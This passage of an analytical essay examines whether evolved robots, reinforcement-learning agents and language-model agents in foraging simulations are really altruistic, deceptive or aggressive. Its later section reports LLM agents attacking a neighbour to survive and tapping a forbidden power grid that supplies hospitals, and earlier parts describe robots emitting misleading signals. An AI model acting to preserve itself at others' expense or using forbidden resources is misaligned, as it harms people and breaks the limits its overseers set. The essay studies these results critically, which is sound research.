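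The robots could not recognise relatives or remember past partners. No single gene controlled sharing, and the effect of one mutation often depended on another. Waibel and colleagues conclude that this kind of altruism needs neither a special gene nor sophisticated thinking.

The experimenters had supplied the sharing output themselves, so evolution only had to determine how the robots used it. Floreano and Keller describe a less direct case. A small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it to the wall, while a large token needed at least two robots to push it and gave one point to every member of the group. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, related robots evolved to push the large ones, even though this lowered their own fitness.

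Unrelated robots may evolve to avoid helping each other. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, foraging robots without memory helped unrelated partners less often than expected by chance, whereas robots paired with clones helped a great deal.

In ordinary moral language, an altruist helps others for their sake. That motive is neither necessary nor sufficient for biological altruism. A robot that shares every item is a biological altruist even though nothing in its network registers what the others need. If a woman nurses a sick friend out of affection, and the friend's later help enables her to raise more children, her motive is altruistic but her behaviour counts biologically as cooperation.

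Whether the robot's sharing is altruistic in the biological sense depends on how the researchers award points as well as on what the robot does. If they gave the robot more points for sharing than for keeping, the same behaviour would count as cooperation, with no change to its network or movements.

### Hiding food and misleading others

The same laboratory studied whether robots would conceal the location of food. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) placed ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only from very close. A robot gained one point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Only eight could feed at once, so robots sometimes pushed each other away.

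Each robot could also emit blue light. In the first experiment, the researchers made the lights go on at random half the time. As the robots evolved to stay near the food, more blue light came from that area, and robots evolved to approach it. The light therefore revealed where the food was, though the robots did not emit it for that purpose.

In the second experiment, the robots' networks controlled the lights. The researchers ran 20 separate lines of evolution for 500 generations, each with 100 groups of unrelated robots. They selected the 20 per cent of robots with the best individual scores to produce each new generation.

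The amount of information the robots' light gave about the location of food peaked at generation 16, then fell because robots that lit up near food attracted competitors. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time.

Selection did not remove the signal completely because, as robots emit less light near food, blue light becomes a poorer guide to food and other robots respond to it less. A robot that still lights up then attracts fewer competitors, so selection against signalling weakens.

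Most of the robots stayed dark near food, which Mitri and colleagues call "information suppression". National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* used the stronger word "deceive" in its headline, and listed "flat-out lies" among the ways animals might alter information. The robots' behaviour was more like keeping quiet about a good fishing spot, which may be selfish but isn't lying.

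An earlier experiment produced behaviour closer to deception. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied the robots' relatedness and whether selection acted on individuals or whole groups. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to emit light far from the food. In 17 of 20 lines, other robots were still attracted to the light. These groups gathered less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

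The researchers suggest that the robots first evolved to approach blue light when it was a useful sign of food, and that robots then exploited this response with misleading signals. In the other three combinations of relatedness and selection, robots signalled helpfully and the lights improved foraging.

In biology, a signal can count as deceptive if it makes the receiver act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. *After 150 years of watching* accepts that such deception may arise in very simple systems, and proposes comparing how complex it is, or in how many contexts it works, instead of asking only whether it occurs.

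To lie, a speaker must believe that a statement is false and want the listener to accept it. The 2007 robots had 30 connections running directly from ten inputs to three outputs, and none of the inputs or outputs represented what another robot expected. Leaving a robot alone in the arena would help test whether it was trying to mislead others. If it still lit up away from the food, this would suggest a fixed response to its surroundings.

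### Does selection make a strategy the agent's own?

Selection arguably differs from design. A Sugarscape agent moves to the richest cell because a programmer wrote that rule, whereas an evolved robot keeps its light off near food because its ancestors left more copies by doing so. The designer need not have wanted or foreseen this. The misleading robots even made their groups less efficient, which would be a failure if the designer's purpose were to collect food.

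One objection is that the designers determined which strategies would succeed. They chose the available actions, what each action used up and where the food was, and changing one of these could make attacks rare or sharing common. *DIRT*, by Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues, presents the simulator behind the million-cell worlds, which lets designers adjust features such as terrain, seasons, smells and sounds.

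Researchers also choose which worlds to study. Hamon and colleagues had to adjust their settings to find a stable environment, and populations still collapsed in three of their five runs. They analysed one run in detail, so their sustainable foragers come from a world where the population happened to survive.

As with human values, the fact that a strategy came from outside the agent does not settle whether it is the agent's own. Cases where the same design produces different outcomes are more informative. When Floreano and colleagues selected related robots as groups, 12 of 20 lines evolved to light up near food and 8 to light up near poison. Signalling food was more efficient, scoring about 260 points against 197, but no line switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signals or the responses to them would have disrupted communication.

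The arena, scoring and sensors were identical in all 20 lines, so to predict whether a robot will light up near food, we need to know something about its network or ancestry. The signalling system was not fully designed in the sense used here, but chance mutation accounts for the part that design does not explain. A robot can have a disposition of its own, in this limited sense, without having any view about how to treat other robots.

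Agents with the same policy can also behave differently. Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, evolved single agents to follow a chemical trail and then put clones of them together. The clones behaved differently from one another because they interacted. In a similar experiment, reported in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (2024), 1,024 agents shared one network, but some stayed in one area while others roamed. Disturbing a settled group could make its members roam too, so the roaming reflected the agents' circumstances rather than an adventurous character.

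Selection can also shape what an agent finds rewarding. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, learns during its life to obtain more of that reward, and passes on a mutated version. The reward function is closer to a value than a fixed response is, because the agent uses it to judge the results of its own actions. But a reward for eating or moving does not depend on what happens to other agents.

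## Strategies learned from reward, and the dispute over "aggressive" agents

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's network while the agent plays, according to which actions earn points, whereas an evolved agent usually keeps the same network for life.

In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained pairs of agents in this way to collect apples, and news sites reported that its AI had become "highly aggressive". To judge that description, we need to know how the agents learned to attack each other when attacking earned no points.

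### How an unrewarded action becomes valuable

The game was Gathering, in which each agent stores a Q-value for every action, its forecast of future points. In Q-learning, training corrects this forecast after each step:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here o is what the agent saw, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and o′ is what it saw next. max Q(o′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the new situation. As before, γ is the discount rate, and α determines how far one experience moves the estimate.

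Suppose an agent has a rival in its sights, and its estimate for firing is 2. It fires, earns nothing and removes the rival from the game. With no competition for the apples, its best next action has an estimated value of 4. If γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, the new estimate for firing is 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 4 − 2), or about 2.2. Similar experiences move the estimate towards 3.96. The estimate rises because of what tends to happen after firing, so the agent can learn to fire without disliking its rival.

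There are too many possible views to list in a table, so Leibo and colleagues used a small neural network to produce the Q-values. It learned from a constantly refreshed store of 100,000 experiences. The agents moved entirely at random at first, and by the end of training they still chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. Firing was one of eight actions, so at that rate an agent that never preferred to fire would still have fired in about 1 per cent of its steps.

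The two agents were also independent learners, meaning that each treated the other as part of its environment. When one agent's policy changed, the other's environment seemed to change, but neither reasoned about what the other was learning or wanted. Joel Leibo, the lead author, told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intent, as the Daily Herald's *Will our robot overlords kill us or cooperate?* reported.

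Some researchers call such learners "self-regarding". *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses "independent multi-agent Q-learning", for precision. The technical name describes these agents better because they have no concept of a self.

### Apples, beams and scarcity

Each apple in Gathering is worth one point, and neither agent gains or loses points when the beam hits. An apple grows back after a set delay, and two hits remove a rival for a set delay. Leibo and colleagues varied both delays and trained agents for 40 million steps in each version of the game.

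The measure of aggressiveness was the number of times agents fired, divided by the time both were in play. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly, and also when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When later learning changed the rate of firing, it nearly always raised it.

A simplified calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every two steps. Removing a rival takes 5 steps, during which the agent collects nothing, and gives it 25 steps alone:

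| Apples growing per step | Intake per step with a rival | Intake per step alone | Gained while alone | Lost while aiming | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

If a hit removes the rival for 50 steps, the net gains in the first two rows rise to 9 and 3. The third row does not change, because an agent that already has more apples than it can pick gains nothing from being alone. In the real experiment, agents also did not learn to attack where apples were very abundant, no matter how much weight they gave to future rewards.

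In ecological terms, exploitation competition leads to interference here when it is strong enough to make removing the rival worth the time.

### "Greed" and "fear" as differences between payoffs

The paper also says that agents may defect out of "greed" or "fear". In game theory, to defect is to pursue one's own gain at the other player's expense, and "greed" and "fear" are differences between payoffs. If both players cooperate, each receives R, and if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. Greed is T − R, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss avoided by defecting against a defector.

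The paper's standard examples have these payoffs:

| Game | R | P | T | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and either greed or fear is positive.

Gathering has no single "defect" action, so Leibo and colleagues built the payoff table from whole policies. They used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They played samples of these policies against each other and averaged the scores. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

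Greed was positive in these cases because removing a peaceful rival left more apples for the attacker. Fear was positive because two attackers tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fired at an attacker did not get that time.

The researchers calculated these differences after training, and the agents never compared T with R. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two differences as measures of "dilemma strength", a term less likely to make readers imagine a frightened agent.

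### Larger networks and the Wolfpack game

In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was greater. Some wolves found each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

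Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents and compared the results in both games:

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Fewer |
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Fewer |

The larger network made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. If greater capacity made agents aggressive or selfish in general, it should have reduced cooperation in both games.

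The researchers suggest that a larger network can learn the more difficult behaviour. In Gathering, attacking is harder because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, which a peaceful agent can largely ignore. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder because it requires coordination, whereas a lone wolf only has to catch the prey. This explanation fits both results, but the study compared only two network sizes and did not test the explanation separately, for example by making the beam easier to aim.

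The effect of patience has a similar explanation. An attack in Gathering brings apples only later, so an agent that heavily discounts the future has less reason to attack. A larger store of experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it. Each of these changes affected how often the agents attacked without changing their attitude to their rivals.

### From aggressive policies to aggressive AI

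The paper uses "highly aggressive" to describe the policies that agents learned when apples were scarce or removals were long, and IFLScience later traced the phrase to that discussion. HuffPost UK's headline, *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*, applied the phrase to the AI itself. The article promised insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines, but then described Wolfpack and concluded that AIs adapt to the situation they face.

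ScienceAlert wrote that DeepMind turns to such strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". The agents could not have sensed that they were about to lose, because they saw only a picture of the nearby cells and had no memory of how many apples anyone had collected. The article also claimed that aggression appeared only with more complex networks, but the smaller networks, too, fired more as apples became scarcer, though they fired less often than the larger ones.

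Other coverage was more cautious. Fortune's *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (Morris, 2017) presented the study as a test of how learning machines work together "or occasionally, as it turns out, don't". DeepMind's blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), compared the agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory.

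Several writers objected to the whole discussion. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, said the experiment tells us "nothing at all". He argued that if the rules of a game allow players to shoot, nobody should be surprised when an AI shoots. Nor should anyone expect it to have a crisis of conscience, because nobody has programmed it with a "guilt module". In his view, machines learn what we teach them, so people who don't want AI agents to shoot should not give them guns.

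REINS, a research group on responsible AI, made a similar point in *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017). The post says that whether to cooperate "all depends on the game", and that the system has not acquired compassion or morality and only "optimises a function". It calls the difference between the two games "fairly obvious", but the outcome was evidently harder to predict than that suggests. The post itself reverses the results, reporting that greater complexity produced more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

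Payne (2017), who studies war and strategy, took a position between the headlines and the dismissals in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*. Payne pointed out that human cooperation developed through natural selection and conflict between groups, whereas DeepMind's agents made decisions for individual gain, so they fought for different reasons than people do. But Payne expected that groups of AI systems will still face scarce resources and may come into conflict over them, and that their tendency to cooperate may differ radically from people's.

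### How much the rules explain

Loukides is right about why the agents could attack each other. The designers gave them a beam that removed rivals, and they awarded points only for apples. The reward did not include the rival's interests, and the agents had no other reason to consider them. So we can't infer malice from the attacks or kindness from the peaceful behaviour in richer worlds.

Every agent in Gathering had the same beam, so its presence cannot explain why some agents used it much more than others. Scarcity of apples raised the rate of attacks, and agents with different networks could learn to attack at different rates even in the same world with the same reward.

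Loukides could reply that people also chose the supply of apples and the size of the network, which would make the attacks designed behaviour in a broad sense. The experiment would still be informative, because a designer who wants to prevent attacks without removing the beam needs to know which choices encourage them.

Loukides also takes the study to suggest that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning, not as a reflex or out of fear or enjoyment. The agents show no sign of fear or enjoyment, but "reflex" is a fair description of a network without memory that turns each view directly into an action. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation.

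Once training stops, an agent that learned its policy where apples were scarce may keep firing where they are plentiful, even if firing no longer helps it. The researchers placed such policies in other versions of the game, but they used the matches to estimate payoffs, not to measure whether the firing continued. The study is therefore better evidence of what agents learn under different conditions than of how stable a learned tendency is.

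### The same weapon in later experiments

More recent work with the same game suggests that agents can have a beam and not use it. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write policies for Gathering as computer code. Ten agents ran the same program. The model then received the results and revised the program three times.

In one version, the model received only the average reward per agent, while in the other it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both, the model was instructed to maximise average reward, and the extra measures were presented as background information.

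Gallego inspected the generated code and found that programs written with reward-only feedback contained elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When the feedback also included the extra measures, the models wrote programs that never attacked and divided the map among the agents, giving each the area closest to it.

Yet the total reward was almost the same with both kinds of feedback. When Claude wrote the code, the group of ten collected 3.47 apples per step with reward-only feedback and 3.53 with the extra measures. When Gemini wrote it, the figures were 4.58 and 4.59. A designer looking only at the reward would have had little reason to suspect that the two kinds of feedback could lead to such different behaviour.

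The comparison with DeepMind's agents is limited because the incentives differ. DeepMind's agents learned separately, so one could gain at the other's expense. In Gallego's version, the program is supposed to raise the group's average reward, and an attacker only removes a copy of itself from that group.

In a related game called Harvest, attacks can protect the food supply. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all where agents have picked an area bare. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) describes three stages that earlier researchers found. The agents first explore, then harvest so much that the apples run out. Finally, they learn to remove one another with the beam, and the apples recover because fewer agents are left to eat them, not because the agents restrain themselves.

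Wu tried reputation as an alternative. Each agent uses a fixed rule about good and bad behaviour to form opinions of the agents it sees, and exchanges those opinions with its neighbours. An agent's reputation affects its reward. Under this system, the agents collected more apples and behaved more peacefully. Because the designer built a reason for peace into the reward, this change is weaker evidence of something new in the agents than a peaceful habit that appeared without such a reward would be.

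### Flocking to a successful neighbour

Reward training can also bring agents together even when they earn nothing for being in a group. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, trained 50 agents in a wrap-around square with sides of 50 units and 100 food targets. An agent earned one point for each target it found. It could not see the targets, only other agents within a 45-degree cone and whether they had recently found food. At each step it continued straight ahead or turned in a random direction.

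The researchers compared two rules for food:

- Under the "cooperative" rule, a target that an agent had just used was temporarily unavailable to that agent alone, so others could still use it.
- Under the "competitive" rule, it was temporarily unavailable to everyone.

Both names describe the food supply. In both cases, each agent learned separately, using its own rewards, and the agents could not block or attack each other.

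With short-range vision, agents under the cooperative rule found food no faster than a blind agent would. They searched alone, mostly in long straight stretches. When their vision reached a certain range, 6 units in one setting, their efficiency jumped and their policy reversed. Each agent turned at nearly every step, staying in much the same area, until it saw a successful neighbour, then moved straight ahead towards that neighbour.

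A short calculation shows what the new strategy had to beat. An agent moving in a straight line travels an average distance of

T = 1/(2rρ)

before it meets a target, where r is the distance at which it can collect one and ρ is the number of targets per unit of area. With r at 0.5 and ρ at 100/2,500, or 0.04, this is 25 steps. Seeing further does nothing to shorten this search, because the agent cannot see food. It does make following others faster, so beyond some range following becomes the better strategy. The researchers' fuller model reproduces this pattern, though only approximately, since it assumes sparser food than the simulations had.

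The agents began to cluster at the same range of vision at which they changed strategy. Just below that range, they were more spread out than chance would produce, because they tended to turn when they saw a neighbour that had not found food. An observer might conclude that the spread-out agents disliked company and the clustered ones sought it, though both earned points only for food.

Under the competitive rule, agents needed a considerably longer range of vision before they began to cluster. An agent that followed a nearby successful neighbour arrived to find the target still empty, so following was useful only when the neighbour was far enough away for the food to return during the journey.

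This supports Bennati's earlier finding that agents may approach others because a feeding neighbour is a sign of food. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, found a similar effect with an evolutionary method. Their foragers were selected only for storing as much food as possible, but still gathered when the researchers removed all the food. They gathered more closely when their reserves were low, and sooner when the researchers set part of their network to register low reserves. In that world too, the foragers could pass through each other, so a collision constraint might make crowding less attractive.

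### Farmers and "cheaters"

In the studies so far, agents could only take food or fight over it. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let four agents produce it. The 30-by-30 grid had three kinds of plant: a nourishing but uncommon crop, a weed that crowded it out, and a wild plant that provided a little food. Agents could carry seeds and water, harvest plants and clear weeds. They earned points for eating and were penalised slightly for actions, but received no reward for farming itself.

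The agents learned to farm only when the wild plant was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards. A full cycle of summer and winter lasted 40 steps. With a γ of 0.999, food 40 steps away is worth 96 per cent as much as food now, so preparing next summer's crop can be worthwhile. With a γ of 0.9, it is worth less than 2 per cent as much.

Where both conditions held, the agents lived on the wild plant at first. Over hundreds of thousands of training episodes, they began to clear weeds in summer and to spread water and seeds in winter. They also moved around less as they came to depend on the crop.

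The researchers then changed the supply of the wild plant during training. Agents that started with plenty of it foraged, switched to farming when it became scarce, and kept farming when it became plentiful again. Agents in the same world could therefore forage or farm, depending on their earlier experience. The program reset the map at the start of each episode, so the difference had to come from the agents' trained networks, not from fields they had already planted.

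This is good evidence that an agent's history matters as well as its present environment. It does not show that the farmers were attached to farming, because farming still benefited them. Hamon and colleagues point out that farming could bring higher rewards even where wild food is abundant. The foragers had not discovered farming because foraging already worked well enough. The experiment leaves open whether the farmers would have kept farming once it no longer benefited them.

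Farming also failed to develop in groups of more than about five agents. The researchers attribute this to "cheaters", which eat the crop without helping to grow it. Suppose that tending the crop reduces an agent's reward by 1 unit and adds 5 units of food, which all the agents share equally. With four agents, the one that does the work gets back 1.25 units and gains overall. With six, it gets back only 0.83. Each agent then learns to leave the work to others, and nobody farms. This world has no promises and no rule about who should water the crop, so these agents have not broken any, though the word "cheater" suggests they have.

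The problem disappeared when the researchers let agents with high enough rewards copy themselves and removed those with low rewards. Each copy started with its parent's trained policy. In the setting that favoured farming, the population grew towards the limit of 32 and the crop flourished. The researchers call this "social learning" and a "firewall" against cheaters, although the program copied cheaters by the same rule as farmers. No agent learned by watching another, so the mechanism is closer to inheritance combined with learning during life. The researchers describe it as a minimal stand-in for how people pass on knowledge.

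### Stealing or sharing

An even smaller experiment shows how easily people can label agents without enough evidence. *Building a minimal multi agent society*, by the hobbyist boxingbytes (November 2025), describes a world of four agents. Each agent lost one unit of health per step and died at zero. A piece of food restored 20 units, but an agent had to collect and store it before eating. The only reward was −1 for dying.

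An agent that faced another could take all the food the other was carrying, an action the author called "stealing". In training, agents survived better, on average, when they stole more. The author remarked that stealing "can also be thought as a collaborative strategy", because it can help to feed a starving agent, but was not sure why more stealing went with better survival.

The original name was reasonable, since the agent that loses its food cannot refuse. But the loss may have been small, because food in this version grew back however much the agents took, so a well-fed agent could collect more. Moving food from an agent that doesn't need it yet to one about to die could then keep both alive.

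Causation could also run the other way. If agents survive longer for some other reason, more of them are around carrying food, so there are more chances to steal. The training runs were very unstable, even when they started from the same settings, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

A better test would be to place two trained agents side by side and vary their health and food stores, which each can see in the other. If agents mostly take food when they are starving and the other is healthy, the action redistributes food to where it is needed. If healthy agents take food just as readily from starving ones, "stealing" is a more accurate description. In both cases, the agent has learned only from its own death or survival.

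## Language models placed in foraging worlds

Evolved and reward-trained foragers start with random networks, so all their behaviour comes from evolution or training on the grid. A language model has already learned from human text, so when it reads that its energy is low and another agent is nearby, it can draw on many human accounts of theft, self-defence and generosity.

A language model's choices are harder to explain than those of a Sugarscape agent, whose rule we can read, or an evolved robot, whose selection history we can trace. If a language model attacks its neighbour, the cause may be its training, the wording of the prompt or the situation on the grid, and an experiment has to vary these separately to tell them apart.

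### How a language model takes a turn

Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, from August 2025, used a 30 by 30 grid. An agent gains 50 units of energy when it steps onto an energy source and uses 150 to produce an offspring. Besides moving, an agent can share energy, attack, send a message and write a note to itself. Before choosing an action, the model summarises its situation and, because the prompt asks for them, writes its "thoughts and feelings".

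The model's network stays the same during a run. Its behaviour changes only because it receives different text or because the researchers allowed randomness in its replies.

The models gathered two to three times as much energy when the program listed objects by their relative positions, such as food at (2, 0), as when it drew a map out of text characters. They made long moves more often than a random walker would. Masumori and Ikegami compare this to area-restricted search, but many different rules can produce long moves, as the dispute over Lévy walks showed.

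Some of the agents' language came from outside the experiment. One agent with 343 units of energy and plenty of food nearby decided to stay where it was, and wrote about "colony sustainability". The rules do not mention a colony, so the idea evidently came from the model's training.

### Two hungry agents and no food

In the starkest test, two agents started side by side in a world without food, each with 20 units of energy. An agent that stayed still and silent used 1 unit per step, so it could last about 20 steps. It could roughly double that by killing its neighbour and taking its energy. Sharing energy could only lengthen one agent's life by shortening the other's.

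Masumori and Ikegami ran these trials with their default prompt, and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The models were versions from October 2024 to May 2025:

| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
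| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

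Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but their figures suggest six per condition. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-sixth. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials would give these figures if the agents shared twice in one trial and never in the other five.

GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials with the default prompt and in one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence made no difference and the six attacks fell at random among the twelve trials, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 8 per cent of the time (in 74 of the 924 ways to choose six trials from twelve). The framing effect is plausible, but six trials per prompt are too few to establish it.

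The counts of zero attacks are uncertain too. A model that attacked in a quarter of such trials would still make no attacks in six trials 18 per cent of the time. The contrast between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku is better supported, because by the same method a gap of five attacks to none would arise by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

The article is also inconsistent about Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one passage, the model stops attacking only under the default prompt, but the table shows the reverse. The table is probably right, because the text elsewhere reports a 50 per cent attack rate for the Gemini models under the default prompt. If so, the added sentence reduced attacks in two of the three models that ever attacked.

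### The case for a survival instinct

Masumori and Ikegami see "genuine survival instincts" in these results. They trace these instincts to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They think the drop in GPT-4o's attacks supports this, because an agent has less reason to fight for its life in a game.

That explanation requires GPT-4o to have treated its death as real under the default prompt and as pretend under the prompt with the added sentence. A simpler explanation is that the model continued each prompt with text that fit it. The added sentence changed neither the amount of energy nor the consequences of running out.

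The default prompt also accounted for much of the agents' behaviour. It stated no goal of survival, but it included a warning that an agent without energy would die and a statement that agents could "attack and kill" others to get their energy. It therefore described both a danger and a way to postpone it. In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and saw similar tendencies. This makes the word "kill" an unlikely cause, but the stated benefit of attacking remains a possible one.

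A test for an instinct could keep the rules but remove the language of life and death. For instance, the prompt could call energy "credits" and say that a piece without credits leaves the board. If GPT-4o still attacked as often, the vocabulary of dying could not be the reason, though the attacks might still be a strategy for winning rather than an instinct.

A second experiment tested whether agents would follow an instruction that endangered them. The prompt told each agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. In one version, the path crossed poison, and the prompt warned that any agent that stepped on it would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisonous. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the poison.

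Only GPT-4o clearly both attacked to stay alive and avoided the poison. If one instinct explained both results, the other models that attacked to stay alive should have avoided the poison too. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the food trials but always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused to cross the poison. A model could also have refused for the sake of the task, because a dead agent cannot collect treasure.

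Masumori and Ikegami account for such differences by saying that some models protected themselves, some produced offspring and others looked after the group. But if attacking, sharing and reproducing all count as survival-oriented, hardly any behaviour in these worlds could count against the theory. Reproduction is particularly weak evidence because the prompt listed it as one of six possible moves. An agent with enough energy would reproduce about one step in six if it chose at random.

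### A disposition, a role or an imitation

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved differently in the same world with the same prompt, and this difference is still unexplained. Each model may have a stable disposition, which should then appear in other worlds and persist when the prompt is reworded. Or each model may take on whatever role the prompt suggests, in which case small changes of wording should change its behaviour a great deal.

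The model may also be imitating what people in its training text do in similar situations. This is compatible with the other two explanations, since a model could pick up a lasting habit by imitation. The imitation explanation is hard to test because human text describes both starving people who kill and starving people who share their last meal.

Later studies have used other models, but they also changed the world and the prompt, so none replicates the two-agent trial. In the nearest comparison, *Survival at Any Cost?* (September 2025), Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with 11 models. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, losing a unit of power each turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid. The prompt warned that tapping the grid would take electricity from hospitals and homes.

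Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, even when it was short of power. Other models tapped it often, and nearly half of the models did so substantially more when power was scarce. Some simulations had up to 36 violations even where agents had enough power to survive without taking more, so the need to survive cannot explain these violations.

The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with a stable disposition against harming others, since the model did not attack in the earlier world either. But its generosity did not carry over. Agents in Mohammadi and Yavari's world could give power to one another, but the average number of gifts was effectively zero across the models. Giving was harder there because both agents first had to go to the same table, and the prompt made survival the main goal. Even so, anyone who called the model altruistic after the first study would have predicted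 its behaviour in the second poorly.

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave agents a "guilt" number that rose when they tapped the grid and a "satisfaction" number that rose when they helped. Once a number passed a threshold, the program added a description of the feeling to the prompt. Violations fell by up to 54 per cent, and cooperation rose more than tenfold from a starting level of almost zero. The researchers call this mechanism an internal moral compass. It works by adding sentences to the prompt, so the improvement is also good evidence that models adopt the role a text gives them.

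Newer models respond to wording as well. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, published in July 2026, tested five small open models from the Gemma 4, Nemotron 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. This world has no map. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions and spend it by writing, including when they reason. The energy cost of a reply is

C = kTS^α

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes and S is its size. With k at 0.015 and α at 0.5, a reply of 1,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

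All the prompts made staying active the primary motivation, and also told agents to maximise either their own energy or everyone's combined energy. With the shared goal, agents began donating to restart others, sometimes shutting themselves down by doing so. The change of instruction explains this well, but a survival instinct does not, because it should have kept the agents from shutting themselves down. When the researchers added an option to sabotage others, agents rarely used it, though some with the selfish goal gave self-serving advice. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only as an analogy and do not suggest that the agents are alive.

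### Four moral types from one model

A single model can also behave as if it had several different moralities. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, simulated a society of hunter-gatherers in text. Agents lose health over time and regain it by gathering plants or hunting animals, which is dangerous alone and safer in a group. They can also give away health, rob and fight. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four types:

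- Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat others well in return.
- Kin-focused agents help only their relatives.
- Selfish agents help nobody, including their own children, but still want to reproduce.

Each run started with two agents of each moral type, and children inherited their parents' type. GPT-5-mini made every agent's decisions. Before acting, an agent had to check, among other things, whether its plan was faithful to its type.

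Another model, GPT-5, then guessed the agents' types from their behaviour and was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guesses. Two rewordings of the prompts made little difference. The same network produced all four types, so the differences between them must come from the text of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe each agent's behaviour as instruction-following. They wanted to learn which types would survive, which the prompts did not specify.

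They counted the runs in which each type still had living members at step 80. More than one type could survive:

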